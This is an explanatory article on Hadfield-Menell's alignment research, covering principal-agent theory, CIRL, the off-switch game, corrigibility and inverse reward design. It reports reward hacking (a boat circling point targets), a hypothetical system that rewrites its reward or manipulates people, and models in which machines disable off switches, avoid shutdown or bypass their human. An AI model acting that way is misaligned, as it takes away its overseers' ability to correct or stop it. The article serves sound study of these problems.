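# Dylan Hadfield-Menell's alignment research and MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group

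## What does it mean to treat AI alignment as a principal-agent problem?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their users, and society more widely, would want them to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), approaches it through a comparison with economics. In economics, a principal, such as an employer or shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a worker or manager, to act on the principal's behalf. The principal-agent problem is how to get the agent to do what the principal wants when the principal can't monitor everything the agent does or specify everything it should do. In Hadfield-Menell's work, the principal is one or more people and the agent is a machine.

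The comparison makes sense because engineers usually build an AI system by writing down a goal and letting an optimisation algorithm find behaviour that meets it, rather than by specifying the behaviour step by step. In reinforcement learning, the goal is a reward function, which gives a numerical score to every action in every situation, and the system learns to maximise that score. The reward function a designer writes down may differ from what the designer wants, in which case it is a proxy reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses a common example from the company OpenAI, which trained a system to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system with the game's points, and it learned to spin in circles around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

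Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to avoid part of the difficulty. People compare outputs, and engineers fit a reward model to those people's choices, then train the AI system to score well on that model. The reward model is also a proxy, although it is learned.

### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The problem is older than AI. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, collects cases of organisations that pay for one thing and hope for another. One insurance company gave its claims staff a yearly rise of 5 per cent for outstanding work, 4 per cent for ordinary work and 3 per cent for gross negligence. Three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the whole rise, and the company got attendance instead of the performance it hoped for. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists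 who examined people for competency hearings earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of capacity. In 1993, 570 of the 598 proceedings ended in a verdict of incapacity, though the count alone does not prove that the fee decided the cases. Kerr blames, among other things, managers' fondness for simple numerical standards and the fact that some parts of a job are much easier to see than others.

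Economists trace the problem to hidden information. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does (moral hazard) or may not know the agent's costs and abilities (adverse selection). A contract can sometimes solve this. If the agent alone knows what a project costs, does not mind risk and has enough money to pay up front, the principal can sell the agent the project for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns and so has every reason to choose well. In general, though, no contract recovers everything the two parties lose to hidden information.

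*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the principal-agent problem in AI from the one in economics, where an employee has their own desires. In AI, the paper argues, misalignment arises "entirely from the information asymmetry" between principal and agent. If designers could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it in. The paper models this as a game in which a human and a machine both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is.

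### Hadfield-Menell and the Algorithmic Alignment Group

Hadfield-Menell earned bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT, according to the MIT School of Engineering's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, and then a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan co-chaired the thesis committee. In the thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell argues that incomplete or incorrect incentives create a conflict between a system and the people it acts for, and that systems can reduce this conflict by responding to uncertainty about the true goal. Hadfield-Menell also argues that researchers can model the situation as an assistance game, the general form of the game in the 2016 paper. Hadfield-Menell moved to MIT in 2021, according to Imbue's podcast page *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021).

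Hadfield-Menell, now an associate professor, describes the Algorithmic Alignment Group's current research as interpreting and evaluating the internals of AI systems, learning robustly from human feedback, and designing the social structures needed to oversee such systems. The group is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and its aims include policy as well as theory and algorithms. Stephen Casper, its most prolific student author, co-wrote 20 of the 31 papers it lists for 2022 to 2025. Casper worked there mostly on safeguards, audits and finding flaws in models. Casper has since finished the doctorate and become an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to *Stephen Casper (Cas)*, a profile by the research-mentoring programme MATS. Among the others, Phillip Christoffersen has worked on contracts between learning agents, Andreas Haupt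 on recommender systems, R. J. Yew on law and policy, and Rachel Ma on machines that assist people in open-ended everyday tasks.

### Why contracts are incomplete, and rewards too

Gillian Hadfield, the co-author of the 2018 paper on contracts, is an economist and legal scholar. The paper starts from the ideal of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the two parties perfectly, but nobody can write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which looks complete, leaves out what both parties would take for granted, that the seller need not deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop and the buyer need not pay if the peas are rotten.

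Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take economists' reasons for gaps in contracts and look for a counterpart to each in reward design. People writing a contract cannot think of every circumstance, and designers likewise overlook side effects. Drafting contract terms takes time and money, as does engineering a reward. Some terms are useless because no court could verify them, much as some rewards are useless because no known technique can teach a system to pursue them. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to learn more and renegotiate later, and a designer may likewise release a system with a rough reward and plan to revise it.

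The economists' last reason applies less well to AI. People negotiating a contract sometimes don't mention a contingency because raising it would reveal private information, but nobody negotiates with a machine over its reward function. The authors find only a loose parallel, in designers who hide some information from a learning algorithm so that it generalises better. They conclude from the whole comparison that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so the designer's task is to find the best incomplete reward.

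Economists have studied how a principal should reward an agent who has several tasks when only some of them can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the example of a teacher. Pay that depends on test scores draws effort away from whatever the tests miss, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Similarly, a repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gets mechanics who talk customers into repairs. In both cases the principal does better by weakening an incentive, even though it works well for the measured task. By the same argument, a strong reward for speed in a self-driving car will swamp the weaker signal for considerate driving, which is harder to reward. The designer should therefore set the reward for speed below the level that would give the fastest safe trips.

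A second piece of advice is to include in the system's reward the wider returns to which its task contributes, which is the analogue of selling the project to the agent. An algorithm that tags photographs on a social network might also earn reward for the size of the network or lose it for bad publicity. The paper offers this as a line to explore, but it seems to me the weaker suggestion because network size and publicity are proxies too, and the paper cites evidence that optimising for clicks can damage a network's longer-term engagement.

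### The boxes and the vase

The paper's central example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns reward for each box. After deployment, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with exactly the same contract, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

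Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to what lawyers call implied terms. Courts and shared norms supply the missing clause, as both parties knew they would when they made the agreement. The worker may have to pay for the breakage, may lose the job or a good name, and may feel ashamed, whereas the robot has only its reward function.

A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, or for any change to the surroundings, but the right action depends on the situation. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" shows this by varying the story. In one version, the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A human worker finds the right action in each case by predicting what the community would punish. The paper argues that a fixed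 list of values would therefore be as hopeless as a complete contract. On this view, a machine needs to be able to read a community's norms, whatever they are, and count a predicted judgement of wrongdoing against an action. This differs from learning people's preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group and can't be learned from any one person's wishes.

This argument is a conjecture, with no algorithm or experiment to support it, and its contrast between worker and robot is dated. The contrast fits a robot that has learned only from a reward for moving boxes, but a language model has learned a great deal about vases from human text. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn norms from a community's debates. It uses 48 rules absent from their training data, because a model might otherwise rely on norms it had already learned. Developers now also write general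 guidance for situations that specific instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports, warns that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt. Lawyers make the same point about contracts. A model that knows a norm may still struggle to apply it well. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) described interpreting human rules as difficult even for the most advanced systems of its time.

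### Silly rules

To read norms, machines need some model of how norms work. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) looked at rules that seem to have no point. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits, and silly if it does not, as with most dress codes. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá of Brazil. Awá men smoke their arrow feathers, use only dark ones and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, of which the men used 9. A machine that learned to make arrows by working out which steps help them fly would drop many of these practices. It would also break the rules of the group, whose members mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

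"Legible Normativity for AI Alignment: The Value of Silly Rules" argues that groups keep silly rules because they carry information. Members of a group gain from important rules only if enough bystanders punish violations, and nobody knows exactly how many will. Each time a rule is enforced, silly or not, members learn more about how willing their neighbours are to punish violations.

The simulations put 100 agents in each group and ran 1,000 groups per setting. Agents met in pairs, one as the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other as a bystander. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not, so being in a group was worthwhile only if more than half its members were punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gained nor lost anything. Punishers gave up a small amount of their payoff to signal their type, and any agent could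 leave its group permanently. Silly encounters were added to the important ones, so when nine in ten rules were silly, an agent had ten encounters for every important one.

Each agent estimated the share of punishers as α/(α+β), where α is the number of punishers seen so far plus a starting value, and β is the same for non-punishers. In a settled group, the starting values were 30 for α and 20 for β. To simulate a shock to confidence, the authors changed them to 1.2 and 0.8. Both pairs give an initial estimate of 0.6, but seeing a single non-punisher now lowers it to 0.4, compared with about 0.59 before the change.

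In settled groups, the more silly rules a group had, the more often it shrank or collapsed. After the shock the result reversed, as long as the burden of signalling was small. About 75 per cent of groups in which nine in ten rules were silly survived 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers was then lowered to 0.4, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster, which was the better outcome because their members were better off leaving.

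The condition on cost matters a great deal, because at a signalling cost of 0.02, groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly even without a shock. The model also assumes that each agent's type is fixed and that rule-breakers obey whenever a punisher is watching, so it shows how silly rules could help a group but not whether human groups have them for that reason. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to simulations in which agents learn by reinforcement. The practical lesson for AI in the 2018 paper is that a machine that gives all enforced rules equal weight will, in an emergency, cut back on following the important ones as readily as the dress code. The paper also raises, without answering, the question of whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars, would deprive people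 of the information those rules provide.

### Contracts between learning agents

Contracts can also be used literally. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let selfish learning agents sign contracts with one another. Each contract sets how reward is transferred between agents, depending on the state of the game and what everyone does, and the transfers always sum to zero. One agent proposes the contract, and any other can veto it.

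In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who both cooperate get −1 each, and two who both defect get −2 each. A lone defector gets 0 and leaves the cooperator with −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. A contract can change this by requiring a defector to pay the other player 1.5. A lone defector and the cooperator then get −1.5 each. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it yields −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both players accept the contract because each expects −1 with it and −2 without it.

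The paper proves a general version. Suppose all agents observe the full state of the game, one agent proposes contracts, and the range of possible contracts is rich enough. Then every subgame-perfect outcome, meaning one where no agent could gain by changing course at any point in the game, maximises the agents' total reward. The other agents will accept nothing worse than what they would get without a contract, so the proposer can get at most the total reward minus those fallback amounts. It therefore does best by making the total as large as possible. But the proposer then takes the entire gain, which the paper identifies as a flaw. The guarantee also fails if two or more agents can propose.

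Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a river is clean, but cleaning brings no reward, so selfish agents neglect the river. The contract in this game rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove. Standard training with contracts worked in simple games but did poorly in Cleanup with more agents. The researchers therefore added a phase in which agents practise under randomly drawn contracts before they learn which ones to propose and accept. With that phase, contracts did at least as well as a single controller for all agents in the three more complex games, except in two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much room that there was hardly a dilemma. In a simpler investment game, the single controller did better.

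The authors designed each family of contracts by hand, and no agent can breach a contract, because signing directly changes its reward. The method also takes each agent's reward as given. It can get agents to cooperate with one another, but if their rewards don't match what people want, they will cooperate toward the wrong goal.

### Does a theory of incentives fit a machine with built-in goals?

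Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise an obvious objection to the comparison themselves. Incentives exist to move someone who would rather do something else, but a machine has no prior wishes to overcome, because its designer chooses its goal. They answer that the machine's goal comes from the stated reward function, so once training has begun with a reward that differs from what people want, the two sides are in conflict whether or not anyone intended it. Each does well by its own measure, even at the other's expense. They call a system in this position weakly strategic. The boat that circled its targets is an example, even though it did no plotting.

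A strongly strategic system could go further and rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people to keep its goal. The authors treat this case as speculative, but they think economics may help. Employers can use education as a signal of ability when it is easier for able applicants to obtain than for others. Similarly, a system's readiness to ask for human input might signal that its goal is close to the human's, since human intervention would hinder a misaligned system more. But the authors recognize that a system could exploit this by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with the human. Existing economic models may need changes to cover such cases. A commenter on the online essay *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* suggests a model in which the agent is more powerful than the principal.

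Principal-agent results about measurement carry over to AI most easily. The teacher example depends on what happens to unmeasured tasks when something optimises the measured ones, and it makes little difference whether the optimiser is a person seeking a bonus or an algorithm. Results about bargaining carry over less easily. In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell concedes that an artificial agent's preferences are "much more of a blank slate" and that strategic reasons for leaving a contract incomplete fit one person and one robot poorly. Those reasons apply again when a second person is involved, such as when a designer and a user want different things.

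The 2016 paper claimed that a designer who knew the correct reward function could simply program it in. A harder problem with this claim is that training on a reward favours behaviour that scored well during training, so the finished system may pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. A principal could then convey everything they want and still get an agent with aims of its own, which would make the machine more like a human employee than the paper allowed.

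In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) extends the principal-agent framing. LaCroix agrees that a machine has no inherent values, and distinguishes three sources of misalignment: objectives that miss the true goal, information that people lack about the system, and principals who disagree. Any one of these is enough to cause misalignment. A system with a perfectly specified objective may still fail people who cannot check its outputs, and a transparent, accurate system may serve one group while harming another. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, which means deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. In predictive policing, one of the paper's examples, the system uses biased arrest records as a measure of crime, and the communities it affects most have the least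 power to correct it.

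## Will a machine that is unsure of its goal learn it and accept being switched off?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from the 2016 paper of that name, is a game in which a human and a machine share a reward function. The function contains a parameter, θ (theta), which stands for what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players start out knowing how likely each value is. At every step, both observe the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.

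The name CIRL comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that explains it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in that method. First, a machine that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would watch people get their morning coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. Second, a machine that only observes misses what people do when they teach, such as showing where the spare coffee is. In CIRL the machine's aim is always to maximise the human's reward, so both benefit when the human teaches the machine and it learns θ.

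The machine needs to track only the state of the world and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible value. Because θ is the only thing the human knows that the machine doesn't, past actions affect future reward only through the state they produced and the evidence they gave about θ. The proof introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees what both players see and gives the human a rule listing an action for every possible θ. This turns the two-player game into a planning problem for one decision-maker. The proof also assumes that human and machine can agree on their strategies beforehand, which the authors concede is infeasible in practice.

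### Why a good teacher does not act like an expert

In the paper's example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at the start θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An "expert" demonstrator, who acts as if the machine weren't there, makes two staples for a reward of 1.02. The machine infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the immediate reward is 1.00, or 0.02 less, but the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

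Making one of each gives a total reward of 51 whatever θ is, while making staples gives 92(1 − θ). The two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.55. An optimal teacher makes one of each between those values, whereas an expert does so only at 0.5. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to depart from the expert behaviour that many learning algorithms assume.

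Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. The researchers drew 500 random settings of the reward, which depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator visited several good areas. Teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure, including how much reward the robot later lost through its mistakes about the goal. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the teaching algorithm was designed around how the robot learned, so the experiment doesn't show that people would teach this way.

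*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building game to show that a robot that expects expert behaviour can be impossible to correct. Two blocks already stand in a stack, the human places a third and the robot places the last. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side and places the first one there. Someone with the other goal would have done the same half the time, so the move favours the human's true goal by only two to one. If the robot's initial probability for that goal was b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b). An initial probability of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top. If b is below one third, the human can't prevent the wrong structure.

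The robot can fix this by treating the move as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted a block on top could have put one there without losing any reward, so a block at the side clearly indicates the other goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives optimal play in games where the human can signal each goal without losing reward, provided the human is close to perfectly rational. Many tasks lack such signals. In the office-supplies game, for instance, the human at θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to be understood.

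### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their model, a machine can take an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets the action proceed or presses the off switch.

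Let π(U) be the chance that the human lets an action of value U proceed. The machine's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the machine's belief about U. The first term is what waiting is worth, and the second is the best the machine can do without asking. A rational human permits the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. With such a human, Δ is never below zero, and it is above zero whenever the machine thinks that U could have either sign. The machine has nothing to lose from the switch, since the human will press it only when the action would do harm.

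Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for a rational human is worth 9, because the human blocks the action when U is negative, so the incentive to wait is 2. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11e, which exceeds 7 only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The more confident the machine is that the action is good, the less human error it takes to remove the incentive to wait. If the chance of the bad outcome falls to 1 per cent, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only while e is below about 2 per cent.

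The paper derives a general version of this trade-off for a belief that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the machine's expected loss if it were switched off at random. Uncertainty outweighs that loss only if the human's choices follow U closely enough.

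In a simulation where the machine received a noisy signal of a customer's wishes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at picking an action worth proposing, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. The loss in usefulness grew steeper as the number of possible actions increased, which is a bad sign for systems that can do many things.

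### What the result depends on

Uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to defer to them only if it is already trying to serve them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building such a machine as a difficult open problem in itself.

Even a machine with the right aim needs a sound prior, meaning initial beliefs that include the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a case where a programming error breaks this condition. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it brings either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ instead. That machine always rates the risky action above the safe one, whatever the human orders, so it has no reason to obey a command to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and the resulting −50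 lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human expects to lose by using the machine at all.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown command, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the human can give that command, it will. Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward matches the value the machine expects to lose by shutting down, even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it. Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on an entire prior and reward function being free of mistakes.

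*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial reply. It simulates a robot that receives orders, infers the human's preferences from them and then decides whether to obey. The robot obeyed too little when its model left out features the human cared about, and obeyed more when the model included irrelevant ones, so designers can err towards including more features. One kind of robot in the study should also obey nearly every first order, so an early refusal suggests that its model is missing something and that it should fall back on obedience. Carey answers that a system protected against some kinds of error is still incorrigible when it has other kinds. That seems right, since a sign error is a different kind of error from a missing feature.

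The incentive also lasts only while the machine is uncertain. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one available. Within the model this is a success, because the robot produces more value for the human than it would by obeying blindly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this danger the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them. The loss of deference does little harm if the machine's prior was sound, because it now knows what people want, but if the prior was wrong, the machine stops accepting correction when it matters most. "The Off-Switch Game" also concedes that a machine with another source of information might disable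 the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Whether a machine should accept being switched off also depends on how good the human's judgment is. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Tobias Wängberg and colleagues later reworked the off-switch game so that the machine's best move can be calculated for any belief and any pattern of human error. Deferring to a fallible adult can still be reasonable, but the machine has to judge whether its principal is more like the adult or the toddler. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience while machines' models of people remain unreliable.

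The human in the original game also knows what the action is worth. Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the machine see different things. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Suppose a machine has checked some files and knows that deleting them is worth +10, but the human sees only a warning and would refuse. Waiting for the human yields 0 and deleting the files yields 10, so the machine bypasses the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing. Explaining its reasons would help only if the human could check them.

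One way around this is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber's game and gives the machine a small set of separate utilities, ranked so that the higher ones always take priority. The ranking guarantees corrigibility without requiring the machine to be unsure of anyone's preferences. But it loses the main attraction of the off-switch result, which was that a machine would defer because it wanted to help.

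The argument for waiting also rests on a theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse. The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine might not value learning this way. Some rules for choosing under risk lead an agent to turn down free information, and nobody can assume that training will produce an expected-utility maximiser. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that people may have no single utility function to discover. If some human values can't be measured against one another, no θ is the true one. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and can represent uncertainty only about which one it is.

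### From office supplies to Minecraft and conversation

Solving these games is hard even when every premise holds. At each step, the coordinator in the original proof has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible goal. With 3 possible actions and 10 possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. In 2018 Dhruv Malik, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a more efficient Bellman update, the step in which a planner calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that may follow. Because the human knows θ, the planner can find the human's best action for each goal separately, which means 10 choices among 3 actions. This reduces the computation exponentially, but the problems researchers could solve still had around ten possible goals.

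Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and must learn to understand each other. Their efficient algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over a long game. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The assistant in this version sees the reward after every round, so it gets much more information than the machine in CIRL.

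The largest test so far uses the building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help someone build a house whose plan only the human could see. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most early guesses about where to put a block were wrong and reduced its reward. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the house and the human's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Working with a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house, compared with 7 per cent for the best version of the standard algorithm, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

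The assistants' performance depended on which simulated human they were trained with. Models that only maximised reward finished nearly every house within ten minutes, while real people had completed 80 per cent by then. Assistants trained with those models performed worst. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. This is practical evidence against assuming that the principal is rational.

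They then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones. It was learning from correction, as the theory predicts, but it had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether it would disable one. The researchers also didn't compare it with full RLHF, which they judged hard to apply to this game.

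In Minecraft the house plan stays fixed, but people often work out what they want as they go. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Hadfield-Menell's group, introduces the Open-Universe Assistance Game, which replaces θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12 and later rule out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has met. This partly answers the complaint that people have no fixed utility function, though it still assumes that goals can be counted and added up.

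Exact solutions are infeasible here, so Ma and colleagues use language models to propose sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. They tested the method, GOOD, on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, mostly with simulated users and with language models as judges. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. GOOD scored far better on interpretability, but the scoring guaranteed a gap by penalising any system that didn't display its goals.

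A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model directly found it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, about the same as for the other methods. Better inference can't recover a goal that the machine never considered, which is also Carey's objection to the off-switch game.

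## What happens when the stated goal leaves things out or blends many people's wishes?

Designers overlook things too. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, but the deployed robot encounters lava. Her reward function includes nothing about lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

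The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, rather than as a definition of it. She chose that reward because it gave good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so it is weak evidence of what she wants in other environments.

The paper describes the robot's behaviour by a list of features, φ, such as the number of steps on grass. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote down and w a candidate for the weights she really has in mind. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The probability of the candidate, given what Alice wrote, is then

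P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

A candidate is more probable if it was already plausible and if the behavior that Alice's written reward produces in training scores well under it, compared with the behavior from other rewards she could have written. Z(w) provides that comparison, and β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. With no lava in training, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, so every weight for lava fits equally well. The robot can therefore infer that Alice's choice gives it no information about lava.

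A robot that maximises its average estimate acts as if the average were the truth, so uncertainty alone doesn't change what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate reward functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. Suppose three candidates assign a lava cell +5, 0 and −5, and a detour scores −2. The lava averages 0, so a robot that goes by averages drives across. Under the worst candidate, crossing scores −5, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

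### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always matched in training gave conflicting readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

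In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and no lava indicator. It still avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of those numbers. Every method did worse when software first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the classified terrain was no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers.

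A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method considers only linear rewards, and it fails if no candidate reward is close to the true one. It also assumes that designers' errors are independent, but real designers may repeat the same kind of mistake. The paper suggests that a robot could use its uncertainty better by asking the designer questions.

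*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed that idea. In its example, Alice wants a flight-shopping program to find cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, and never notices that she forgot to account for overnight flights. With the active method, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the second reveals the missing preference.

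In simulations, small questions chosen at random beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better. The test was easier than a real conversation would be, because the simulated designer answered according to the same model of human choice that the program used to interpret the answers.

### When optimising a proxy makes things worse

A machine that optimizes an incomplete reward may do some good before it does harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the harm is inevitable. In their model, the principal values L attributes of the world, but the proxy reward includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, each has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once.

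The first result is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher. The authors point out that this need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable.

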